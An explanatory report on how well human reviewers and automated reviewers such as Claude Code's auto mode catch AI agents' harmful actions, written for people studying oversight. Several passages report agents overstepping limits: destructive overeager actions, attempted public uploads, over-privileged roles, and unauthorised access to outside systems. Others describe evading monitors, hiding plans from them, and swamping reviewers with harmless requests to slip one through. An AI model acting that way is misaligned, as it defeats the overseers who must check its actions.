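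Before training on approvals, developers could check them by having experts grade a sample of the approved actions or by using later evidence, such as whether a payment had to be reversed.

### Experts reviewing their own systems

The strongest evidence that people can catch agents' wrong actions would come from experts who review agents' work on systems they know and are responsible for. If these experts reliably caught rare errors during normal work, the poor results above would reflect the participants more than the limits of human review.

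METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) comes fairly close to testing this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers of three widely used open-source Python projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written code changes to their own projects without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. All the changes in the main analysis had passed automated tests. After adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, METR estimated that they would reject about half of these changes.

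The maintainers' reasons for refusing changes ranged from poor style to code that broke other parts of the program or did not solve the problem. They clearly saw faults that the tests had missed. But they also refused 32% of 47 human-written changes that the same projects had accepted in the past, so some of their refusals must reflect personal judgement or changed standards. The study cannot give a catch rate because nobody had independently established which changes were faulty. The maintainers also had unusually good reasons to be careful, because METR paid them by the hour and added a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly.

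*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined 1,912 concerns that human reviewers raised, as part of their normal work, about the files that tell coding agents how to behave. Three AI reviewers all missed the great majority of them. Among the concerns that all three missed and whose outcome was known, the person who proposed the change acted on 71%. People can thus contribute a good deal when the question is whether an instruction should exist at all. Because the study started from concerns that people raised, it cannot show how many problems they overlooked.

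Maintainers overlook some of the mistakes agents make. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 changes that agents had written to make software faster and that maintainers had accepted. Nine brought no significant improvement or made the software slower. In 17 of the 28 cases with tests attached, the tests also passed on the old, slow code, so passing them did not show that the change worked. Measuring the speed before and after would have been a better check than reading the code.

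### When wrong actions are common

Some people without special expertise also did much better than Anthropic's testers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 34 people from outside the software industry to approve or block each action of a simulated personal assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants blocked these actions 59.6% of the time and allowed the actions the task required 94.1% of the time.

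Participants caught some wrong actions far more often than others. 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling, while 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Some of the people whose approvals Yan counted as misses may have noticed the extra action and thought it was helpful.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested 80 volunteers on requests, half of which were unsafe. The 20 who saw an ordinary approval request stopped 45% of the unsafe ones and about 8% of the safe ones. Groups that saw more of the evidence did better. In one scenario, an agent asked for permission to send a file to an approved auditor. The request looked harmless, but several steps earlier the agent had filled the file with raw invoice data that the user had told it not to share.

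| What people reviewed | How common problems were | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| A coding agent's commands | One dangerous command per session | 14% |
| Code written by an agent | One silent defect in every three tasks | 39% |
| Requests from an office agent | One unsafe request in every two | 45% |
| A personal assistant's actions | Seven unrequested actions in 18 | 60% |

People caught the smallest share of problems where problems were rarest. The studies differ in many other ways, including how obvious the problems were and how long people had to look, so this comparison cannot show that rarity was the cause. The pattern is consistent with the drop in vigilance during Anthropic's sessions.

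The invoice company's rate of one wrong action in 600 is much closer to the rate in Anthropic's experiment than to those in the other studies. Unlike Anthropic's testers, though, its accounts staff would know the work and have a reason to protect the company's money. None of these studies measured how often people catch errors when they have a lot to lose but rarely see one.

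## Can human review be arranged so that it works?

Many reviewers in those experiments faced a run of similar requests, saw only part of what the agent had done, and had nobody checking their decisions. A company can change all of these conditions, so reviewers may be able to improve on the low catch rates.

### How much to ask of a reviewer

The simplest change is to send each reviewer fewer requests. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, published in June 2026, the independent researcher Emre Turan simulates a reviewer who tires as requests accumulate. If *l* is the number of requests so far and *C* is the number a person can review well, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

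*r*(*l*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *l* − *C*)).

The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes on the first *C* requests. After that, the catch rate falls by two percentage points with every request, to a minimum of 20%. With *C* = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, half of them at the 50th and one in five from the 65th onwards.

If dangerous actions can come anywhere in the session, the average catch rate over 50 requests is 87%, because the first 25 have a rate of 100% and the next 25 average 74%. Over 100 requests the average drops to 56%, since the last 36 are at the 20% floor.

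Turan applied the formula to 125 actions by coding agents. Software gave each action a risk score, escalated those above a threshold to the simulated reviewer and let the rest run. A high threshold lets dangerous actions run without review, while a low one tires the reviewer with harmless requests, so that dangerous ones are missed later. For *C* = 25, the share of dangerous actions that ran was lowest, at 42%, when the software escalated 64% of all actions. It was 57% when the software escalated everything.

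Turan tested no real reviewers and assumed the shape of the fatigue curve, and that assumption largely produces the finding that escalating everything is worse. The 125 actions are also a small and unusual set. Turan labelled 83 of them as needing approval or blocking, whereas only one in 600 of the invoice agent's actions is wrong, so 64% is not a suitable target for any company. The formula also overstates how well fresh reviewers perform, since Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

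The formula is more useful for comparing ways to divide the work. If four people split the invoice agent's 12,000 daily actions, each reviews 3,000 and catches an average of 21% of the wrong ones, so the team stops about four of the day's 20 wrong actions. Suppose software instead picks out 100 actions that include 15 of the 20 wrong ones. One reviewer checking all 100 would stop about eight, and four reviewers checking 25 each would stop all 15.

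The order of requests also matters. In the simulation, extra requests do harm only when they come before a dangerous one. If the invoice company holds its payments until the evening and puts the riskiest first, the reviewer sees those while still fresh. Adding routine payments to the end of the list then could not make the reviewer miss more of the risky ones.

An attacker can exploit a reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. When Turan simulated software that escalated 88% of routine actions, an attacker who used 50 harmless actions got the malicious one past the reviewer 40% of the time. When the software escalated only 26%, the attacker needed about 100 to have any chance. Someone trying to defraud the invoice company could send dozens of odd but genuine-looking invoices before the forged one.

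Reviewers who get fewer requests do not necessarily make better decisions. In Yan's experiment with a simulated personal assistant, one group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked only about 40% of the actions nobody had asked for. People who reviewed every action individually blocked about 60%.

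The rules decided little automatically, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they set. Participants personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment does not refute the fatigue model. But it suggests that a company gains little by cutting a workload that people can already handle.

### What to show the reviewer

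Approval requests often contain too little information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that uninformative requests played a part in 31. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but a user who approves it allows the agent to run whatever code that file contains. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. The paper suggests that each request show whether the user can undo the action.

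Hossain and colleagues tested how much extra information helps. They gave four groups of 20 people the same kinds of request with different amounts of detail:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests stopped | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 57% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 68% | 88% | 39 seconds |
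| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 76% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The last version of the screen showed that the agent had built the file addressed to the auditor from raw invoice rows. It did not show whether this broke the user's rule, so the reviewer still had to decide.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of stating the combined effect is uncertain. The adjusted estimate was a reduction in unsafe approvals of about eight percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a 20-point reduction to a four-point increase. When the problem depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests in both more detailed versions.

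Better information also takes longer to read. Reviewing the invoice company's 1,000 daily payments would take more than nine hours at 33 seconds each, compared with four and a half at 16 seconds. That level of detail is much more practical for the company's 100 exceptions than for every payment.

Reviewing a long piece of finished work is harder than judging one request. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, tried to improve how an agent's work is displayed to reviewers in three studies of 12 people each. In the first, participants used Magentic-UI's existing log of steps and summaries. Ten of the twelve completed answers to a question about aquarium passes were wrong. The most common cause, in six cases, was that the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed.

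The second study compared three summaries of finished work: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a checklist of what a correct answer required, which also listed the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist.

Each summary came with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap. But participants' explanations are also evidence against the flowchart. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that an agent visited the right website without showing that it misread the price there.

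For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full log and compared this new display with the old one. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. When they caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old. They judged 77.1% of the answers correctly with the new display and 72.9% with the old, a difference of two answers out of 48. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the two extra correct judgements came from accepting good answers.

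The new display also raised average confidence among participants who missed an error, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. A manager who introduced such a display would see reviewers working faster and with more confidence, and could easily mistake this for better review.

The study had too few wrong answers to rule out a moderate improvement. Participants could also use a web browser to redo the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the display's advantage. The researchers ticked off a requirement on the checklist whenever the agent's record showed it as met, even if the record was wrong. A checklist built this way will repeat the agent's mistakes and show unmet requirements as met.

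The invoice company should therefore have separate software fetch the supplier's bank account number from the register and show it beside the one on the payment, so the reviewer can spot a mismatch in seconds.

Passi and Singh saw a scientist use a similar shortcut in the biology laboratory they observed. An agent had to label each moment in a video of a fruit fly according to whether a leg was on the ground or swinging forward. The scientist plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls, and anyone who knows flies can see at once if this doesn't happen.

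Even this check can miss errors. The laboratory uses one programming language that numbers items from zero and another that numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The plot still looks right, but each label describes the wrong moment. A good visual cue makes one kind of error easy to see, but the reviewer needs other checks for the rest.

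### Reviewing plans instead of actions

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic. These rates don't measure what share of the bad plans or requests users catch, so they don't show that people review plans more accurately. A user who rejected 39% of plans at random would let through 61% of the bad ones.

Anthropic does not report how many of the rejected plans were faulty or how many faulty plans users accepted. Some users may have rejected a sound plan because reading it made them realise they wanted something else. That is a good reason to show people plans, but such rejections are weak evidence of how well people detect danger.

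Plan review lets a person redirect the agent before it acts, with one decision instead of dozens. However, people may trust the plan too much. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), users could add, delete, split or rewrite the steps before an agent carried them out. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite this study as evidence that involvement in planning does not lead people to trust agents appropriately. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

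A plan also cannot show errors that the agent has yet to make. In the aquarium task, the plan to look up the ticket prices was sensible, and the trouble began when the agent could not find one of the prices.

Plan review adds little for routine invoices, since the plans would be nearly identical. It is more useful for disputes. If the agent plans to offer a supplier half of a contested charge, a manager can stop it before the supplier receives the offer. Someone or something still has to check the payment that follows.

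### Organising the reviewers' work

A better screen cannot do much for someone who has been reviewing for five hours or who earns a bonus for clearing the queue. Mitchell and colleagues propose more than 20 measures to support reviewers, several of which concern staffing and incentives. They ran no tests themselves, and much of their support comes from research on earlier automation, medical alerts and AI advice. Five of their main proposals have very different amounts of evidence behind them:

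| Proposal | Evidence from people reviewing agents | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Plant known errors | Anthropic measured testers this way, but did not test whether it improves review | Testing of AI models and of people's attention |
| Review related actions in a batch | People have reviewed finished runs, without a direct comparison with single approvals | Software development |
| Rotate reviewers between tasks | None presented | Studies of people monitoring automated systems |
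| Keep the reviewer separate from anyone who benefits from approval | None presented | General work on effective oversight |
| Practise the work without AI | None presented | Research on how automation erodes skill |

The invoice company could plant errors to measure how often its own reviewers notice a wrong payment, which is otherwise hard to learn. It could add five faulty payments a day to the queue and have software block any that the reviewer approves. After 20 working days it would have 100 results, enough to estimate the catch rate to within about ten percentage points. At three minutes each, the extra cases would cost about €10 a day.

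Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. In the experiment with silent defects, programmers did better just after a visible failure, though the numbers were very small. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers who miss a planted error could take a break, change tasks or get more training.

The results apply only to the kind of error the company plants. A reviewer who catches every duplicate invoice may still miss a changed bank account. The planted errors also have to be clear-cut, because a reviewer who approves a borderline payment may have judged it differently rather than overlooked a problem. When Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers, the cautious one called 45 safe and the pragmatic one called 87 safe.

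Planting errors is also a form of surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers could use the results to judge staff. Reviewers who expect this may start refusing anything unusual. The company should therefore track false alarms as well as caught errors. It could also check whether review time falls while the approval rate stays the same, which Mitchell and colleagues list as another warning sign.

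In batch review, the agent finishes a related set of actions and a person examines them together. This can reveal patterns that are hard to see when requests are reviewed one at a time. Four payments of €15,000 to one supplier look ordinary when they arrive hours apart, but suspicious on the same page. However, reviewers are more likely to skim a long batch, and may approve 50 payments because the first ten were fine. Batch review also works only if the company can delay anything irreversible until the review is done.

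Rotation and practice without AI work well together in an accounts department. Four clerks could each spend 75 minutes reviewing 25 exceptions and the rest of the day on other work, including matching some invoices by hand. They would stop reviewing before fatigue built up, and the matching would help maintain their skills. It is unknown whether this would raise their catch rate. Turan's formula predicts a large gain, but it counts only requests and has no term for rest or recovery.

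The company can also use the hand-matched invoices to check the agent, if the clerks don't see the agent's answers first. Every disagreement between the two sets of results is worth investigating. Mitchell and colleagues recommend having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, because this prevents anchoring. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, also considers the method promising. His 2021 paper, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites experiments in which it improved people's decisions when they had advice from an algorithm. The method roughly doubles the work, so the company could use it only for a sample of invoices or for very large payments.

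Choosing a reviewer who doesn't benefit from approval removes an incentive to approve. A purchasing manager who wants to keep a supplier happy should not review that supplier's payments, and neither should anyone whose bonus depends on clearing the review queue quickly. But the person with the most to gain may also know the most about what the agent was supposed to do, as when developers review code written by their own agents, so a company may need both that person and an independent reviewer.

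Planted errors, breaks, rotation and separate roles have an advantage over a better screen because they do not depend on reviewers noticing that their own attention has slipped. They do take staff time, and Mitchell and colleagues expect no single measure to be enough.

### More than a person in the loop

Passi and Singh think companies rely too much on simply having a reviewer. They argue that a person can intervene effectively only if they know what the agent can and cannot do, can see what it is doing, and can control it. In the systems they observed, developers had put more effort into ways to intervene, such as approval requests and pause buttons, than into helping people understand the agent's work. Reviewers need that understanding to know when to intervene.

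They divide responsibility for fixing this between the companies that build agents and those that use them. Builders should let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. Organisations that use agents should give reviewers time and training, and decide in advance who can stop an agent, revoke its access or make it redo the work. Before signing a contract, they should also secure the right to see the vendor's records after an incident.

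At the invoice company, a clerk who suspects a fault in the agent should be able to halt all payments without first persuading the finance director. Otherwise she can refuse only the payments she sees, while the same fault affects other payments.

Passi and Singh's fieldwork shows in detail why agents are hard to oversee, but it does not show that these recommendations work, because they did not compare organisations that had adopted them with others that had not.

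Green had earlier made a more sceptical argument about government algorithms, such as the scores some US judges use when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and found that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them. By "human oversight" he means a person's judgement when an algorithm produces a particular decision, so his criticism applies most directly to per-action approval and much less to audits.

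Green also argues that a reviewer can make a bad system look acceptable. Detroit police wrongly arrested a man after a facial recognition system matched him to the wrong person. The companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed the investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks that the people who chose the system should be held responsible for such failures.

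Green's alternative is "institutional oversight". Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, a government agency would have to justify the choice in writing and provide evidence that people can oversee the system as planned. The public or an elected body would then have to approve. Green would test the arrangement first on ordinary people in a laboratory and then on the professionals who would use it, and keep monitoring it after adoption. Until such evidence exists, he would assume that human oversight does not work.

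Under many of the policies Green examined, a company only has to have a reviewer, whereas he would require it to prove that the reviewer improves the results. He was writing about algorithms that mostly give one prediction at a time, but his demand for evidence seems at least as reasonable for agents, which give a reviewer many more steps to follow.

The invoice company could run the test before launch, though it does not need a public vote. Its accounts staff would spend full working days approving actions in a copy of the payment system, with known errors at the usual rate of one in 600. Each reviewer would see about five errors a day, so 20 reviewer-days would produce 100 errors and cost about €6,400, roughly the same as five days of approving every action. If the staff stopped only 20 of the 100, the company would know before any real payments went out that it could not rely on approval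 to stop wrong ones.

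## Can an automated reviewer take a person's place?

If the invoice company's staff stopped only one wrong action in five, the company might try using software to review actions instead. Claude Code's auto mode has the most published evidence of any automated reviewer. Anthropic has explained how it works and released several sets of error rates. These rates come from Anthropic or outside firms it worked with, and they cover coding and web browsing, so they are only a rough guide to how such software would handle invoices.

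### How auto mode decides

Anthropic described the design in March 2026. It works in six steps:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without a check. So do actions that the user has allowed with a narrow standing rule.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run unchecked, because a developer can see and undo them later.
3. All other actions go to the reviewer, a second Claude model. These include operating-system commands, web requests and changes outside the project. The reviewer first gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block when in doubt.
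4. If that answer is to block, the reviewer considers the same material again and reasons through it before deciding.
5. If it still refuses, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way instead of working around the block.
6. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and asks a person. If the agent is running with nobody to ask, the job ends.

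The reviewer judges an action by what it would do, even if the command looks harmless. If an agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer checks what is in the script. It treats only what users asked for as authorised, so "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not as permission. It has more than twenty default rules for what to block, such as deleting stored data in bulk, switching off logs or sending internal data outside the company. By August, Anthropic had added a category of actions, including sending secrets outside, that the reviewer should refuse even when the user requests them.

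Auto mode's refusals go back to the agent, so most of them never reach a person. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode refused, and the user decided what to do next. In another case, someone asked for read-only access to billing records, and auto mode stopped the agent when it tried to use a role with full control of the account.

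### What the reviewer sees

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Auto mode removes the agent's explanations, because an agent could talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. It also removes whatever the tools returned, such as the text of a web page, because an attacker could hide instructions there.

Anthropic also tested giving the reviewer other inputs. Adding the explanations and tool results made it do worse on a set of real overeager actions. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked things that users had plainly requested.

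A separate program scans the material the agent reads and adds a warning if something looks like a prompt injection. To succeed, an attacker has to get past this scan, divert the agent from its task, and get the resulting action past a reviewer that never saw the attacker's text. The reviewer also checks the instructions when one agent hands work to another. Without that check, the second agent's reviewer would treat the first agent's instructions as the user's.

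Hiding tool results from the automated reviewer works well for code because many dangerous commands, such as sending passwords to an unknown website, look dangerous on their own. But a reviewer that sees only "pay €8,400 to this account" cannot tell whether the agent took the account number from the supplier register or from a forged invoice. Anthropic acknowledges a similar weakness in coding, where the reviewer cannot tell whether an agent that cancels a job by its number looked the number up or invented it. To check a payment, the software, like a human reviewer, would need to compare the account number on the payment with the one in the register.

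Anthropic has since moved partly in this direction. Auto mode now checks whether a code upload is going to a public or private destination, and whether a command would discard unsaved work. It gets these facts from the environment rather than from the agent, so the agent's explanations still cannot sway the reviewer.

### How often it was wrong

In March 2026 Anthropic reported results on three sets of actions. It measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents. The other two sets were 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside, many of them disguised.

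| | False alarms on real tool calls | Missed overeager actions | Missed attempts to send data outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| With the reasoned second look | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also reverses some correct refusals. Anthropic accepts this because constant false alarms would make auto mode as tiresome as manual approval. A company that could not tolerate a single bad payment might choose the option in the first row.

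The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it represents only about nine missed actions out of 52. The true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The sample may also be too easy, because it leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, after a user said "clean up the PR" (pull request), the agent tried to overwrite the shared record of earlier changes, and the reviewer took the request as permission. Anthropic tried rewriting the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

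A reviewer in an accounts department would have many chances to make this mistake. Suppose the finance director sends an email on Monday approving an early payment to one supplier. On Thursday the agent tries to pay another supplier early, and the reviewer allows it because of Monday's email. Permission for payments therefore needs to be more precise than ordinary conversation and to state the supplier, the amount and an expiry date in writing.

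### The same rates applied to invoices

The March rates come from coding, so the invoice company can use them only as an illustration. Suppose that 12 of its agent's 12,000 daily actions are dangerous, such as payments to the wrong account. With a miss rate of 17% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an average day would look like this:

| | Dangerous actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Software stops | about 10 | about 48 |
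| Software allows | about 2 | about 11,940 |

If a person checked every stop, they would see 58 cases a day. At three minutes per case, this would take just under three hours and cost about €116, compared with 33 hours for approving every action. If the software used only its first answer, it would miss about one dangerous action a day instead of two, but it would raise more than 1,000 false alarms, which would take a person 51 hours to check.

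The person could also approve dangerous actions that the software had caught. About one in six of the 58 cases would be dangerous, a much higher share than in the full stream of actions, which should help the reviewer stay alert. But people who reviewed a simulated assistant in Yan's experiment blocked only about 60% of its unrequested actions, even though these were common. A reviewer with the same success rate would refuse six of the ten dangerous actions here and approve the other four. With the two that the software missed, six of the day's 12 dangerous actions would go ahead. The company should therefore keep a payment blocked unless the reviewer finds a specific reason to release it, such as a matching account number in the register.

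Auto mode as Anthropic designed it would send a person far fewer than 58 cases. If the agent handled each invoice in a separate session of about twelve actions, a case would reach a person only after three refusals in a row. Most refusals would go back to the agent, which would look for another way to do the task.

That works for a coding agent, which can often replace a risky command with a safer one. It works badly for payments, because an agent that cannot pay one account may try another. If the agent made three equally dangerous attempts, and the reviewer had an independent 17% chance of missing each, at least one would get through 43% of the time. The invoice company should send refused payments straight to a person and let the agent retry only harmless steps, such as rewording an email.

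Anthropic says that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a refusal, and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work", but false alarms alone might produce a similar figure. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of at least one refusal. Gusto's figure would be stronger evidence if someone had checked how many of the refusals were correct.

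### Harm in real sessions

Refusals matter only if they prevent harm. Anthropic's evidence on whether they do is its comparison of flagged Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. The account owners had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A reversible mistake in one user's own workspace scored 0 for severity, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

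Unrequested harm with a severity score of 7 or more occurred in 2.4% of auto mode sessions and 6.3% of manual approval sessions. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

Users chose how Claude Code should ask for approval, so the comparison was not randomised. A developer might use auto mode for a small side project but approve each command by hand when working on a live database. Manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if both kinds of review worked equally well. People may also give agents in auto mode longer and harder jobs, which could bias the comparison in the opposite direction.

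Looking only at flagged sessions creates a further problem. Suppose that 10,000 sessions of each kind contain the same amount of serious harm, but the safety systems flag auto mode sessions more often for minor reasons:

| Invented example | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sessions with serious harm, all flagged | 63 | 63 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
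| Share of flagged sessions with serious harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |

In the last row, auto mode prevented nothing, yet the result matches Anthropic's. Readers cannot rule this out, because Anthropic's article does not give the number of sessions or the share of each kind that its systems flagged. Anthropic could have run a much better test when it changed the default in August, by giving auto mode to a random half of new users first and comparing harm between the two halves across all their sessions.

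The analysis still has some value because it covers real work and is consistent with the experiment in which auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than paid testers did. But the size of the gap is a poor guide to how much harm a company would avoid by switching.

### Tests by outside firms

Anthropic also worked with two outside firms that tried to defeat auto mode. Apollo Research, an AI safety company in the UK, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the system it was protecting. Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. Across the shared and unseen attacks together, the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

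On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. For example, if the old version had missed 120 of 1,000 attacks, the new one would catch 60 of those but miss about 18 that the old one had caught. Even a clear improvement can open new gaps, so when a vendor updates the reviewer, a company should rerun all its tests, including those the old version passed.

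The second firm, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection in July 2026. It prepared 72 scenarios in which a successful attack could lead to fraud or the theft of sensitive data, did not share them with Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

If all 720 attempts were independent, the true success rate would be below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. But ten runs of one scenario are likely to end the same way. If only the 72 scenarios are independent of each other, the upper limit is about 4%. Trajectory Labs had also refined its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so an attacker who refined them against the current models might do better.

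The result also shows little about how well auto mode's automated reviewer stops attacks, because the agents resisted nearly all of them without it. With permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, or about twice in 2,160 attempts if each of the three models faced all 720.

The same test gives better evidence on Auto-review, the automated reviewer in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. With the agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time (137 of 720 attempts) when it had full access and no reviewer, and 5.83% of the time (42 of 720) with Auto-review. That is a reduction of about 69%, so an automated reviewer can evidently stop many attacks that would otherwise work, but nearly a third of them still got through.

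Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, paid for this comparison, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Both agents used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs built, without the safeguards in the companies' own browser products. The published results give no false-alarm rate for either reviewer, so they do not show how much harmless work each one blocked.

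Willison wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved prompt injection for Claude Code users, but wanted more independent confirmation. His approach is to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Later that month, an outside researcher reported a working attack on auto mode.

### Errors that agent and reviewer share

In the March design, the agent and its reviewer were both Claude models, so they may share blind spots, as the agents and the judge might in StrongDM's factory. The reviewer's misses over consent may be an example. If an agent takes "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite shared history and the reviewer accepts the action, both have misread the user's words in the same way.

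Hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer keeps the agent from passing on its reasons, but a reviewer built on a similar model can still reach the same wrong conclusion by itself. Anthropic's results do not show how large this effect is, because they include no comparison with a reviewer built on another company's model. Even a different model may make the same mistakes. In the study of human reviewers' concerns about agents' instruction files, three AI reviewers all missed the great majority of those concerns.

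People's errors overlap with the software's too, since Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of the dangerous commands that auto mode missed.

Conventional code is more likely than an AI reviewer to make different mistakes from the agent's. A program that compares an account number with the supplier register doesn't interpret what the finance director meant on Monday, so it cannot misread her in the way the agent and its reviewer might.

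### Who checks the checker?

A catch rate applies only to the actions the reviewer sees. METR tested how much of OpenAI's internal agent activity the company's monitoring covered. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports an estimate that only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's more capable models was eligible for monitoring. If dangerous actions were spread evenly across that traffic, a reviewer that caught 83% of the ones it saw would stop 62% of the total at 75% coverage and 78% at 94% coverage.

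METR also found ways agents could, in principle, have avoided the monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its live safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes.

A check can also be switched off without anyone noticing. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not run on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post about Anthropic's disclosure on the security blog ai.rud.is, notes that the company had not spotted the gap earlier. These filters do a different job from auto mode, but an automated payment reviewer could fail in the same way. If it stopped running, the company using it would see fewer interruptions and might take that as a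 good sign.

Automated searches of past records can also miss things. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by having agents search about 141,000 test records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of records, which staff noticed in August while gathering material for METR. Those records contained a fourth incident.

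Anthropic then searched about 481 million records in two stages, much as auto mode reviews actions. A first scan picked out 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but four known incidents are too few to establish what share of such incidents the search would catch. If it had a 70% chance of finding each one, it would still have about a one-in-four chance of finding all four.

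Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, says the company had extended its monitoring of finished work to most other internal use of its most capable agents. It did this after the incidents, the fourth of which was discovered because people were preparing evidence for an outsider.

### METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring

METR has also tested whether an agent could deliberately get around Anthropic's monitors. One of its researchers spent weeks inside the company, acting in place of a misbehaving AI model. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the researcher fooled or disabled monitors with modest effort, but planned this in notes that the monitors could not see. Monitors with access to the notes would have caught the researcher almost at once. METR therefore thought that current models, which plan in text that software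 can read, would find it very hard to do the same.

That reassurance depends on software reading the agent's reasoning, which auto mode's reviewer deliberately does not do. Anthropic considers the two methods complementary. A reviewer that sees only actions can stop a harmful one even if the agent hides its reasons, while a monitor that reads the reasoning may notice a bad intention behind actions that look innocent. A company that reviews only actions should not rely on METR's conclusion.

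METR was more critical in October. Anthropic had claimed in its August risk report that there was little risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing their own goals. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable of such harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They also thought, based on examples Anthropic had left out of the public report, that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

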